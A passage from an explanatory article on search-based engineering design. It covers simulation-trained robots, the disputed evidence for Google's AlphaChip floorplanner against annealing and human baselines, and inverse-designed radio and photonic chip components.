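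A 5–4 result is weak evidence of which of the two was better, but the drone lost through a weakness that Swift's developers had identified in 2023, recovery after a crash. A simulator can include collisions, but predicting the effects of a bent propeller or a shifted camera is much harder than predicting clean flight. Training also has to continue after the impact, whereas hitting a gate ended Swift's trial, so the network never practised what to do next.

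### Walking, handling and what still fails

Walking has become one of the clearest successes of simulated training, even though walking robots, unlike drones, depend on contact with the ground. In a survey due to appear in a 2026 volume, Aljalbout and colleagues report that four-legged robots trained in massively parallel simulators can cross difficult terrain, and that two-legged robots have followed more recently. Some of these robots adapt as they move. During training, one network has access to the simulator's hidden values, such as friction or load, and a second learns to infer their effects from the robot's recent movements. The second network can then work on the real robot, where the hidden values are unavailable.

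Handling objects has been harder than walking. Simulation-trained arms can reach, rearrange objects on a table and assemble some parts, but small errors in contact matter more. A walking robot can often correct a slight slip with its next step, whereas a part that slips during assembly may jam or fall. Simulators commonly treat contact as occurring at a few points and simplify friction, but real surfaces deform, stick and slide, sometimes all within one grasp.

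Soft objects, wear and camera images are also hard to simulate. Most robot simulators assume rigid bodies, so cloth, food and flexible cables need different and slower models. Gears loosen and motors heat up with use, but a simulator usually represents a robot in one fixed condition, so a controller that works when first tested may work less well later. Simulated images leave out effects such as glare and lens distortion, so engineers often use depth measurements instead, which are easier to simulate convincingly.

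Engineers can also avoid the hardest cases by making a robot move slowly, which reduces the effect of errors in the simulated forces. This is sensible in a factory, but it gives up much of the speed that makes the racing drones impressive. Aljalbout and colleagues say it is still unclear whether simulation will remain a major tool for developing robots.

### One controller for many robots

Randomization gives a controller limited generality. The Delft networks could fly many slightly different drones because they had flown such drones in simulation, but each was trained for the same track. Their vision system also depended on rectangular gates. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that human pilots can adapt to a new gate shape without any training.

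Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a broader controller, a single model that operates three quite different robots, including a humanoid, and carries out many tasks from spoken or written instructions. Its training used data from real robots as well as text, images and video from the web. Its breadth is therefore poor evidence that even a very successful search against one simulator would produce an equally broad controller.

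Simulation can still contribute to general-purpose robot models. Aljalbout and colleagues cite work that improved such models by adding simulated experience to real recordings. Other researchers train a single agent across many simulated worlds. In both approaches, people widen the range of tasks before training starts.

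## Chip floorplanning and the dispute over AlphaChip

Google has used reinforcement learning, the method used to train the racing drones, to lay out parts of its computer chips. The system's developers call the layouts "superhuman". Critics say that simulated annealing, an algorithm from the 1980s, does the same job better with far less computing power. Both sides have published detailed numbers, so readers can check much of what they claim.

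### The placement problem

Designers divide a modern chip into dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing units. Each block contains large ready-made components called macros, mostly memories, and often millions of tiny logic gates called standard cells. Macro placement means positioning the macros so that they don't overlap and the cells and wires fit well around them.

Long wires slow signals and use more power. If too many wires need to cross the same area, there may be no room for them all. Engineers can't measure these effects properly until commercial software has placed the cells and routed the wires. Evaluating one layout can take up to 72 hours, and human designers repeat the process for months, according to Goldie's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Decision-Making*, which includes most of Google's original paper.

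### One macro at a time

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini led development of Google's method, which the company named AlphaChip in 2024. A neural network places the macros one by one, largest first, on a grid that averages about 30 rows by 30 columns. For each macro, it gives every grid cell a probability, and the program rules out cells where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense.

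After the last macro, a fast approximate method places the standard cells, which the program has already grouped into a few thousand clusters. It treats wires as springs that pull connected components together. The network then receives its reward:

R = −(wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Earlier placements earn nothing, so the network has to learn from complete layouts which early choices were good.

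The sum in brackets is the proxy cost. For wirelength, the program draws the smallest rectangle around each set of connected points and adds its width to its height. If a wire must connect points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), the estimate is 3 + 4 = 7. The congestion term is the average congestion in the most congested tenth of the grid cells, and the density term measures how crowded the layout is. The proxy cost has no term for timing or power, but Google's team expected shorter wires to improve both.

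The network can also reuse what it learned from earlier chips, whereas each of Koza's runs started from random programs. For its main results, Google pre-trained the network for 48 hours on 20 blocks from its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips it builds for AI. It then fine-tuned the network by continuing the training on each new block for up to six hours. A pre-trained network can also place a new block in less than a second without fine-tuning, though the result is usually worse.

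### Google's results

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in June 2021. They claimed that in under six hours it produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Their main test used five TPU blocks that were not in the network's pre-training data. The human layouts came from the team that designed an earlier TPU.

In the table, negative slack measures how late signals arrive. Lower is better in every column, and each cell gives the human result first.

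| Block | Wirelength (m) | Power (W) | Worst negative slack (ps) | Total negative slack (ns) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51.12 / 51.29 | 3.74 / 3.59 | 136 / 84 | 47.6 / 23.3 |
| 2 | 62.92 / 59.11 | 3.56 / 3.13 | 75 / 59 | 98.1 / 170 |
| 3 | 20.74 / 20.80 | 1.42 / 1.38 | 18 / 11 | 0.2 / 2.2 |
| 4 | 29.16 / 28.50 | 2.17 / 2.21 | 58 / 52 | 17.9 / 0.7 |
| 5 | 37.99 / 36.59 | 3.23 / 3.28 | 107 / 68 | 97.2 / 141.0 |

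AlphaChip had the smaller worst delay on all five blocks, but the larger total delay on three. Its wires were shorter on three blocks and slightly longer on two, and about 2% shorter on average. These are good results for a few hours of computing, but "comparable" describes them better than "superhuman".

The paper also compared AlphaChip with two other algorithms. RePlAce, an academic program that treats components as electric charges that repel one another, produced unusable layouts for three of the five blocks. Simulated annealing, run for 18 hours, gave on average 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip. For the annealing comparison, Google measured only the terms in the proxy, not final chip metrics.

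### Layouts in production

Google's later evidence comes from chips it has manufactured. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) reports that AlphaChip has produced layouts for every TPU generation since 2020. Goldie gives the figures for three of them:

| Chip | Blocks placed by AlphaChip | Average wirelength saving over human layouts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TPU v5e | 10 | 3.2% |
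| TPU v5p | 15 | 4.5% |
| Trillium | 25 | 6.2% |

Google also used seven AlphaChip layouts in its Axion processors and an unstated number in Ironwood, a TPU announced in 2025. The Taiwanese chipmaker MediaTek extended the method for its own chips. Google reports that this improved the chips' power use, performance and area, but gives no measurements.

The TPU engineers were cautious at first about AlphaChip's layouts for the TPU v4, which scored well but had an unusual shape. They therefore sent only one to the outside contractor that finishes the wiring, along with a human layout of the same block. AlphaChip's layout met every requirement and had slightly better results than the human one.

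An internal study from May 2020 is stronger evidence, because the judges did not know which method had produced each layout. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean describe the study in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). The engineer responsible for each of 20 TPU blocks ranked the layouts by their final metrics, and a panel of seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also produced the best layout more often than the human designers did. Software licences prevent Google from naming the tools, and outsiders can't check the layouts.

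Production use shows that AlphaChip's layouts are good enough to manufacture, and Google has strong commercial reasons not to put poor ones in its TPUs. The average wirelength saving on the blocks AlphaChip placed is harder to interpret, because it would overstate the advantage on a typical block if engineers kept AlphaChip's layout only where it beat the human one.

### The case against the baselines

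Simulated annealing starts with a complete layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It always keeps a change that lowers the cost. It keeps a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability

p = exp(−Δ / T)

where T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. At a temperature of 0.005, for example, a change that raises the cost by 0.005 has a 37% chance of surviving. At 0.0005, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. The search can therefore escape from mediocre layouts early on and settle into a good one later.

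Google's version of simulated annealing could swap macros, shift one to a neighbouring position or flip it. *Stronger Baselines*, an internal paper by a second group of Google researchers, added two more kinds of move and a better starting layout, and reported that annealing then usually beat reinforcement learning in less time. Google refused to approve the paper for publication. According to Goldie and colleagues, a review committee found that the experiments did not support the paper's conclusions.

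Igor Markov, a specialist in chip placement, combined that paper with the first outside tests in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024). He argues that Google beat a weak form of annealing, and that it handicapped RePlAce by giving it clusters of cells, though the program was built to place millions of individual cells. Goldie replies that the clusters improved RePlAce's results.

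Markov also objects that five private blocks are too few for such noisy measurements, and that the blocks used for pre-training may have closely resembled the test blocks. He suggests that Google may have used AlphaChip on less critical TPU blocks because companies like to use their own tools. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, given what a TPU costs to develop.

Markov relies heavily on the agreement between two critical teams, but they are less independent of him than that suggests. Goldie and colleagues say that he co-wrote *Stronger Baselines* and did not disclose this in his article. An earlier version, *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023), discloses that he works for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, and that Andrew Kahng, a leader of the outside tests, supervised Markov's doctorate and reviewed the *Nature* paper. None of this makes Markov's technical points wrong, and Google's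 researchers also have an interest in the outcome.

Markov's article repeats allegations of research misconduct from a former Google employee's lawsuit. Goldie and colleagues deny the allegations. *Nature* put a warning on the original paper in September 2023 while it investigated. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum by Google's researchers. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor as saying that little needed correcting.

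### The San Diego tests

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, made the first outside attempt to reproduce Google's results. They tested the code Google had released and found that annealing, a commercial tool and human designers did better. Goldie and colleagues replied that the group had skipped pre-training, used too little computing power, stopped training too early and chosen old chip technology.

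The group then redid the work in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025 after peer review. The researchers trained one version of AlphaChip from scratch and fine-tuned another from the pre-trained network that Google had released in 2024. They compared both with RePlAce, annealing, a commercial placer from Cadence, and layouts by human experts, some from IBM and ETH Zurich.

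The group created nine test cases by preparing three open-source processors, with 133, 220 and 324 macros, in three technologies: a 45-nanometre process, a commercial 12-nanometre process and a 7-nanometre academic model. Cadence's software placed the standard cells and routed the wires for every layout so the group could compare final chip metrics.

The group also improved its annealing program. The new version ran eighty searches in parallel and, at nine points, replaced the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight. It lowered the proxy cost by up to 26% compared with the group's 2023 annealing, which was already supposed to be a strong baseline, and used a quarter as many processors.

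The table shows the results for the largest design, MemPoolGroup, in the 7-nanometre model. Lower is again better in every column. AlphaChip used Google's pre-trained network because training from scratch did not converge to a usable solution.

| Method | Proxy cost | Routed wire (m) | Power (mW) | Total negative slack (ns) | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaChip | 1.063 | 27.2 | 1,402 | 629 | 112.9 |
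| Annealing | 1.139 | 26.9 | 1,402 | 941 | 10.2 |
| RePlAce | 1.593 | 26.2 | 1,387 | 820 | 0.6 |
| Cadence | 1.541 | 23.3 | 1,343 | 225 | 1.1 |
| Human experts | 1.614 | 24.6 | 1,354 | 193 | under 12 |

In this case, AlphaChip beat annealing on proxy cost and timing but took 11 times as long. Across all nine cases, annealing had the lower proxy cost in six, with AlphaChip's three wins all on MemPoolGroup. Annealing also had shorter wires in seven cases, while pre-trained AlphaChip had less total negative slack in most. Cheng and colleagues conclude that annealing remains superior, which is fair for wirelength and the amount of computing required but oversimplifies the timing results.

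The human experts' advantage is clearer. Their layouts had less total negative slack than pre-trained AlphaChip's in all nine cases and shorter wires in seven of them. Cadence's placer produced the shortest wires of any method in eight cases.

On one 45-nanometre design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, counting each graphics processor as ten ordinary ones. Annealing used 896, and Cadence's tool used fewer than three.

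Most of these comparisons rest on a single run of each method, and the timing results vary widely between runs. When the group trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on one small design, total negative slack ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Wirelength varied much less, averaging 1.01 metres over those nine runs and 0.90 metres over ten annealing runs. The wirelength gap is therefore unlikely to be luck, but a timing win in any one case is weak evidence that one method is better. The same caution applies to the timing figures in Google's five-block test.

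AlphaChip's training was also unpredictable. Of two runs with the same machine, design and random seed, one could produce a good layout while the other failed to learn. Outside researchers have since replicated the group's annealing results.

### How far the new tests answer Google

Google's most serious objection was that the method had been tested without pre-training. Goldie and colleagues compared this to judging a version of AlphaGo, Google's champion Go program, that had never seen a game. In their own test on Ariane, a public processor design, a network trained from scratch needed 48 hours to approach the results that a pre-trained one achieved in six.

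Cheng and colleagues found a smaller benefit from pre-training. On their versions of Ariane, training from scratch took about as long to reach a good layout as fine-tuning did. But pre-training did help on an enlarged, harder version with 532 macros, where training from scratch failed and Google's pre-trained network succeeded. Annealing still produced a layout with 12% less estimated wirelength, in 10 hours instead of 189.

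The group also followed Google's published instructions to pre-train its own network on shifted and mirrored copies of the test designs. This network performed worse than Google's, and pre-training often failed altogether with larger designs or more varied copies. The new study therefore answers the complaint about the lack of pre-training, but it can't show how well AlphaChip performs when pre-trained on earlier versions of the same company's chips, as it is at Google.

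The complaint about computing power is weaker now. The group increased the number of processes that gather experience from 26 to 256. Google had used 512, but its engineers had written that extra ones mainly save time. The group still used eight graphics processors, half of Google's number, with the same total batch size, and cited advice from Google's engineers that eight were enough. It also trained for twice as long as recommended and repeated the runs that failed.

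On Google's own 7-nanometre version of Ariane, the group's pre-trained AlphaChip reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 in Google's published example. This is good evidence that the group ran the system properly. Annealing did better still, reaching 0.750 with 14% less estimated wirelength than AlphaChip.

The new designs only partly answer the objection about old technology. Google's version of Ariane uses a real manufacturing process, but the public files lack the timing and layout data needed for full routing, so the group could measure only proxy cost and estimated wirelength. The other 7-nanometre designs went through full routing but use an academic model of a manufacturing process. Nobody outside Google has compared final metrics on a TPU block.

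Google had also objected to the comparison with commercial software released after AlphaChip. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested versions 19.1 and 20.1 of Cadence's tool, which predate the *Nature* paper, on one 7-nanometre design. The wires in the resulting layouts were only about 5% longer than with the newer version and still shorter than with AlphaChip.

The new results support Google on one point. The program that groups standard cells had used a rough starting layout from commercial software. The *Nature* paper did not mention this, which Markov treated as an important omission, and the 2023 tests suggested that the starting layout improved wirelength by up to 10%. Goldie and colleagues removed it in a test on a TPU block and saw no loss of quality. When the San Diego group repeated its own test with the newer code, it also found no benefit from the starting layout.

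### How well the proxy predicts a good chip

AlphaChip's layout has the lowest proxy cost of the five in the MemPoolGroup table, so an engineer choosing by proxy cost alone would have picked it, even though it has the longest wires. The human experts' layout has the highest proxy cost but the best timing.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the proxy on AlphaChip's own output. They took 30 layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane, all with proxy costs below 1.0, and put each one through full routing. They then calculated Kendall's coefficient, which compares the layouts two at a time:

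τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means the proxy and the final metric rank every pair the same way, and 0 means the proxy is no better than chance. The last column converts each coefficient into the share of pairs ranked correctly, ignoring ties.

| Final metric | τ with proxy cost | Pairs ranked correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routed wirelength | 0.402 | 70% |
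| Power | 0.320 | 66% |
| Total negative slack | 0.090 | 55% |
| Cell area | 0.058 | 53% |
| Worst negative slack | 0.051 | 53% |

With 30 layouts, chance commonly produces correlations of about 0.13, positive or negative. The proxy is therefore somewhat useful for predicting wirelength and power, but these layouts give no evidence that it predicts timing.

Goldie and colleagues had criticized a similar test in the 2023 paper because it used only layouts with good proxy scores. The criticism is statistically reasonable, since a proxy can separate terrible layouts from good ones and still rank the good ones badly. But an optimizer chooses among good layouts at the end of its search, so a poor ranking does the most harm there. Goldie and colleagues also note that another research team found that similar measures do correlate with final metrics, and that weak proxies are common in machine learning.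 Goldie takes a stricter view in her dissertation, warning that "we are solving the wrong problem" if the proxy doesn't track the true objective well.

The weights in the proxy matter as well. The San Diego tests gave wirelength a weight of 1 and the other two terms 0.5 each, partly on advice from Google's engineers. For AlphaChip's MemPoolGroup layout, the cost was

0.072 + 0.5 × 1.170 + 0.5 × 0.812 = 1.063

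where the terms are wirelength, density and congestion. Wirelength contributes only 7% of the total, so cutting it by a tenth would improve the score no more than cutting density by 1.2%.

Goldie gives much smaller weights for the original experiments, 0.01 for both density and congestion. With the dissertation's figures for Ariane, those weights would make wirelength almost 90% of the cost. The San Diego runs therefore weighted the cost terms differently from the published method. Goldie and colleagues had complained that the 2023 tests did not adjust the weights for older technology, and the new study used the same weights in every case. The choice of weights may explain some of AlphaChip's extra wire, but it can't explain why annealing usually reached a lower proxy cost, because both methods minimized the same sum.

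Later researchers have tried to rely less on the proxy. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning the reward from experts' layouts, which reflect concerns such as power delivery that a simple formula leaves out. *DiversePlace* (2026) describes a system that keeps a varied set of good layouts, because the one with the best proxy score may not make the best chip.

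### Superhuman by which comparison?

Annealing lost clearly in Google's test but won most of the San Diego comparisons on the proxy, which shows how much a claim of progress can depend on the baseline. The San Diego comparisons used a better annealing program, but the test designs also differed, so the program may not account for the whole change. Still, Google's result was never good evidence that reinforcement learning beats annealing in general, because Google's annealing program lacked moves and starting layouts that other researchers soon found useful.

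Because the test data is private, outsiders can't tell how closely the pre-training blocks resembled the test blocks, how much effort went into the human layouts, or how Google chose which five blocks to report. Markov's suspicion that training data leaked into the tests remains unproven for the same reason. Any overlap between the released network's training data and the San Diego designs would have helped AlphaChip in those tests, so it couldn't explain why AlphaChip lost.

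Both sets of results could be accurate. AlphaChip may beat Google's engineers on TPU blocks, after practising on many similar ones, and still lose to experts on unfamiliar processors. That would make it a valuable specialist tool, but it is not superhuman on the public designs, and any claim that it is superhuman would rest on a comparison that only Google can inspect.

Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* results by an outside group as of November 2025. A year earlier, a reporter for *Communications of the ACM* had asked Google for benchmark results for the article "Updates Spark Uproar" and received none. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told the magazine that people could not call Google's claims wrong, but that the company could have published results on public benchmarks. Google could do so by running its production version of AlphaChip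 on the San Diego group's test cases, which would not reveal any TPU designs.

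## Radio and photonic components that people cannot explain

Radio components are easier to judge than AlphaChip's layouts because a few numbers describe what each one does, simulators predict those numbers well, and a laboratory can measure them on a finished chip. Several research groups now design such components by search, and some of the results look unlike anything an engineer would draw.

At tens of gigahertz, the shape of the metal on a chip matters as much as the transistors it connects. Engineers usually start from a template, such as a coil or a symmetrical divider, and adjust its dimensions. *Dall-EM*, a paper on generating such shapes with AI, points out that templates exist for simple parts that work over a narrow range of frequencies, but not for many parts with more complex behaviour. Inverse design starts from the desired behaviour and computes a structure that produces it.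 The evolved NASA antenna, built from bent wire instead of flat metal, was a forerunner of this approach.

### A grid of metal squares

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University has done some of the best-known work. *Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits*, a 2024 conference paper by Karahan, Liu and Sengupta, describes a search for networks that split or combine signals. Each candidate is a square 0.4 mm across, divided into a grid of 25 by 25 pixels. Each pixel either contains metal or doesn't, so there are 2⁶²⁵ possible layouts, or about 10¹⁸⁸.

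Engineers describe such a network by its S-parameters, which relate the waves leaving each connection, or port, to the waves entering the others. Each S-parameter is a complex number whose size gives the relative strength of the wave and whose angle gives its timing. Squaring the size gives the fraction of the power that gets through.

A full-wave simulator calculates S-parameters by solving Maxwell's equations, the basic equations of electromagnetism, throughout the structure. This is too slow for searching hundreds of thousands of layouts. The group therefore trained a surrogate, a convolutional neural network of the kind used to recognize images. It takes the grid as a picture and predicts the S-parameters at nine frequencies between 24 and 80 GHz.

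The researchers first trained the network on random layouts, using about 236,000 quick, coarse simulations. They then refined it with about 150,000 simulations that were more accurate but too few to train a good predictor on their own. On roughly 10,000 test layouts, the average error in an S-parameter was at most about 0.28. That limit is loose, because the magnitude of an S-parameter in such a network can't exceed 1. It was therefore important to check the finished designs in HFSS, a commercial full-wave simulator.

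The search is a genetic algorithm with a population of 4,096. The eight best layouts pass unchanged into the next generation. To produce each of the others, the program draws 256 layouts at random, crosses the best two and mutates the result. A generation takes about three seconds, so 100 generations, or about 400,000 candidates, take five minutes.

Those five minutes don't include generating the training data, which took about 386,000 simulations, nearly as many as one search would need without a surrogate. The method saves time mainly because engineers can reuse the surrogate for new targets. The group did much the same for antennas on a 12 by 12 grid, reporting 428,000 simulations for training and about two minutes per search (Karahan, Shao and Sengupta, *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*).

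The best-known figure for the speed-up comes from a related project by Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* reports that the researchers designed a component 300 micrometres across in about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods. That is about 5,000 times faster, but the six minutes almost certainly doesn't include the simulations used to train the neural networks. The researchers built some of the designs, which performed much as the networks had predicted.

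### Scoring a signal splitter

For a splitter, Karahan, Liu and Sengupta minimized a cost of this form, added up over the nine frequencies:

C = Σ (a₁|t₁ − |s₁|| + a₂|t₂ − |s₂|| + a₃|θ − φ| + a₄B)

Here |s₁| and |s₂| are the predicted strengths of the waves at the two outputs, and t₁ and t₂ are their targets. θ is the predicted difference in timing, and φ is the target difference. B measures the error in the balance between the outputs, and the weights a₁ to a₄ can vary with frequency.

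One splitter had target output amplitudes of 0.5 and 0.86, which correspond to 25% and 74% of the power. A candidate with outputs of 0.45 and 0.80 at a given frequency would miss by 0.05 and 0.06, adding 0.11 to the cost function if both weights were 1. In HFSS simulations, the finished splitter delivered at least 69% of the incoming power to its outputs from 24 to 72 GHz.

The first three terms of this score follow directly from the specification, but the researchers added the fourth after seeing that it improved the balance. For an amplifier's output network, they also penalized any layout without a direct metal path between the power supply and the transistors, because the amplifier could not work without one, however good its S-parameters were.

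### Measured amplifiers from Princeton

The group used two of these networks in an amplifier for the high-frequency bands of 5G. One divides the incoming signal between two arms, and the other combines the amplified signals. People designed the transistor stages, and the network between them used conventional sections of transmission line.

The finished chip had a peak gain of 17.5 decibels, which multiplies the power by about 56. It multiplied the power by at least half that much from 23.6 to 37.3 GHz. Karahan and colleagues found that these measurements agreed well with a simulation of the whole chip. The search had aimed for low loss in the output network from 24 to 40 GHz, so the amplifier's useful range ended slightly below the top of the target range. The paper doesn't compare the amplifier with a human design.

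An earlier amplifier from the group has a clearer baseline. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) reports that it works from 30 to 94 GHz, with a maximum output of 47 to 89 milliwatts and an efficiency of 16% to 24.7%. Liu, Karahan and Sengupta say this range is wider than that of any other reported silicon amplifier for these frequencies with a peak efficiency above 20%. The amplifier was therefore superhuman in bandwidth within that class at publication. The claim doesn't extend to power or efficiency, and the search produced only one metal network in a circuit that people otherwise designed.

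By 2025 the group was using search for more of the circuit. *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs* combines inverse design with reinforcement learning and presents amplifiers for frequencies between 30 and 120 GHz. (RFICs are radio-frequency integrated circuits.)

Sengupta described this work for a wider audience in *IEEE Spectrum* in June 2026. *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026) quotes Sengupta comparing one amplifier to "an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code". The group now also uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into an image step by step. The model produces a layout ready for manufacture in about six minutes.

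Toohey writes that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* says more cautiously that the layouts matched experienced engineers' designs and sometimes outperformed them. The more cautious claim fits the 2023 amplifier better, since its record was for bandwidth alone.

### Seven layers of metal and no surrogate

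Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California (USC) use a simpler search, described in the university article *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026). The program starts from a familiar shape, such as a spiral, on a three-dimensional grid with up to seven layers of metal. It flips pixels at random and runs a full simulation after each change. It keeps the change if performance improves and undoes it otherwise.

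This avoids the surrogate's errors but allows far fewer trials. Gruet mentions thousands of combinations, compared with about 400,000 in five minutes at Princeton. The search takes days, still much less than the six months to a year an expert team can need.

Chenna says that generating enough training data for a surrogate would take decades, because one component can have 10³²⁴ layouts. The number of layouts can't be the whole reason, since Princeton's surrogate learned to make useful predictions from a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸⁸ layouts. The computation needed to simulate seven layers may be a better explanation. Even so, *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (Dreossi, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) applies a learned model to components with several layers.

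Tower Semiconductor manufactured the USC chips with its standard processes. *Inverse Design of Multilayered Pixelated mm-Wave Power Amplifiers* reports measurements of amplifiers for the W band (75 to 110 GHz). The search generated the whole core of each amplifier, including the transistors, with little human intervention. Gruet reports an efficiency of over 30%.

The comparison with human designers is vague. Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, says the results go beyond what he could design himself. Gruet also reports that a later amplifier, for receiving weak signals, performs better than conventional approaches, but gives no figures for either claim. Hashemi's judgement of his own limits is some evidence, though he also supervised the work.

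### An old amplifier with a new combiner

Researchers at Tampere University and Chalmers University of Technology applied the surrogate method to a Doherty amplifier, a 1936 design that uses one transistor for ordinary signals and adds a second for the peaks. The design is useful for 5G because 5G signals are usually well below peak power, where a simple amplifier wastes most of its energy.

Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026), in *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier with Pixelated Output Combiner*, used a convolutional network and a genetic algorithm to design the metal pattern that combines the outputs of the amplifier's two branches. They built two prototypes and measured both at 2.75 GHz. Each delivered more than 25 watts, with a maximum efficiency above 74%. At an eighth of full power, the efficiency was still above 52%, compared with about 28% for an ideal class-B amplifier,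 a standard simple design.

That textbook figure shows the benefit of the Doherty arrangement, which a person invented, and is little evidence about the benefit of the pixels. The amplifiers are well measured, but the paper's abstract gives no result for a human-designed combiner with the same transistors, so it doesn't show whether search beat an engineer.

### Photonic parts and the limits of manufacture

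Photonic chips guide light instead of electric current, and their designers adopted inverse design earlier. They often use a method that needs far fewer simulations than a genetic algorithm. The program lets the material at each point vary smoothly between two substances, and calculates how a small change there would affect the score F:

∂F/∂ε(x) ∝ Re[E(x) · E′(x)]

Here ε(x) is the material's response to an electric field at point x. E is the field when light enters normally, and E′ is the field from a second simulation that sends the wanted output backwards. From these two simulations, the program can work out how to improve the design at every point. It repeats this many times, gradually pushing each point towards one of the two materials.

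A shape designed this way may be impossible to make accurately. *Inverse-designed photonics for semiconductor foundries* (2019) describes an earlier attempt at a commercial factory whose devices performed quite differently from the simulation because the manufactured shapes differed from the designed ones. The 2019 project succeeded with four devices, including a three-way splitter.

Researchers deal with this problem by including the factory's limits in the search. *Fabrication-constrained nanophotonic inverse design* (Piggott, Petykiewicz and colleagues, 2016) allowed no curve with a radius below 100 nanometres. The resulting three-way splitter measured only 3.8 by 2.5 micrometres and lost about 14% of the light. A search can also score slightly thicker and thinner versions of each shape, much as NASA's engineers scored their antennas with small random errors. In radio chips, square pixels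 help because they pass the factory's design checks more easily than round ones.

The most widely reported photonic result of 2026 came from Harvard University and the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light. Photonics Online's *Algorithm-Designed Photonic Circuits Beyond Human Intuition* says the team designed, built and tested three kinds of component, each about 500 times smaller than conventional designs. One kind separates colours of light, another sorts light by its spatial pattern, and the third reflects light. The underlying paper, *Inverse-Designed Silicon Nitride Nanophotonics* (2025), describes how the team used gradients and tested the components experimentally.

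These mirrors are compared with human designs on size. The best ones reflect 98.5% of the light, so about 22% remains after 100 reflections. This is impressive for mirrors a few micrometres across, but Photonics Online doesn't report how much light a conventional mirror would reflect. Smaller mirrors are useful when many must fit on a chip, though an engineer with more room might choose a larger one that loses less light.

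*Inverse Design of Integrated Photonic Components for Visible-Light Applications* (2026) goes further by comparing some of its components with conventional designs. It covers bends, crossings, splitters and several other parts, and tests them by simulation and experiment.

### Layouts that nobody has built

Some searches produce designs that are tested only in simulation. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023) describes one that Mario Krenn and colleagues used to design gravitational-wave detectors. These instruments send laser light along different paths and compare the beams to detect passing gravitational waves, which change the lengths of the paths by much less than the width of a proton. In simulation, some of the new designs were more sensitive than the next-generation detectors people had planned.

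The comparison is reasonable in that the human baseline was also an unbuilt design. But a full-size detector has arms kilometres long, so researchers can't make a batch of prototypes and measure them, as they can with chips. If the simulation leaves out an important source of noise, the advantage could shrink or disappear. The layouts are promising proposals, but they have beaten human designs only in simulation.

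The same caution applies to a radio transmitter for 240 to 251 GHz. *TACS-RF* (Nagulu, 2026) describes how a language model designed the transmitter's parts semi-autonomously using commercial software. The reported output of about 3 to 4 milliwatts comes from detailed simulation. At such high frequencies, measuring the finished chip would be a valuable check.

### What is known and what is missing

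"Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said of the Princeton designs, according to The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. Chenna and Hashemi say much the same about theirs. These remarks do not mean that the chips work by unknown physics.

Researchers know where every piece of metal sits in these components. Maxwell's equations predict the response of the whole pattern, and measurements of the finished chips agree well with the predictions. Adrian Thompson's evolved tone detector was more mysterious, because no simulation reproduced its behaviour.

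What engineers lack is an explanation shorter than the simulation. In a simple tuned circuit, for example, the frequency depends on the inductance L and the capacitance C:

f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

To lower the frequency by 10%, an engineer can increase L by about 23%, because 1/0.9² is 1.23. No similar formula shows which pixels to change in a grid of 625, where the current in each piece of metal affects the others, so the engineer has to run another search to move the design to a new frequency.

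Engineers could find out which pixels matter most by flipping each one and recalculating the response. With Princeton's surrogate, all 625 tests would take about half a second. The results might not explain how the pixels work together, though. Some pixels may hardly matter, because the splitter's score did not penalize useless metal. Part of the design's strange appearance could come from this unneeded metal, which would be similar to the redundant rotations in NASA's evolved antenna program.

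The lack of an explanation makes faults harder to diagnose, and the searches do produce faults. TUN's *AI Revolutionizes Chip Design, Slashing Costs and Time* quotes Sengupta as saying there are "pitfalls that still require human designers to correct". But Karahan and colleagues don't report how many of their layouts failed the final simulation, so it is hard to tell how often an engineer has to step in.

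Search can also produce designs that people understand. Electronics For You reports that the Princeton system can generate layouts closer to traditional ones, which engineers can analyse and debug more easily. Krenn and colleagues worked out the ideas behind some of their unorthodox detectors after the search found them. For the radio chips, a useful next experiment would be to build a readable layout and an unrestricted one for the same specification, and measure how much worse the readable one performs.

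## Language models that write the candidates

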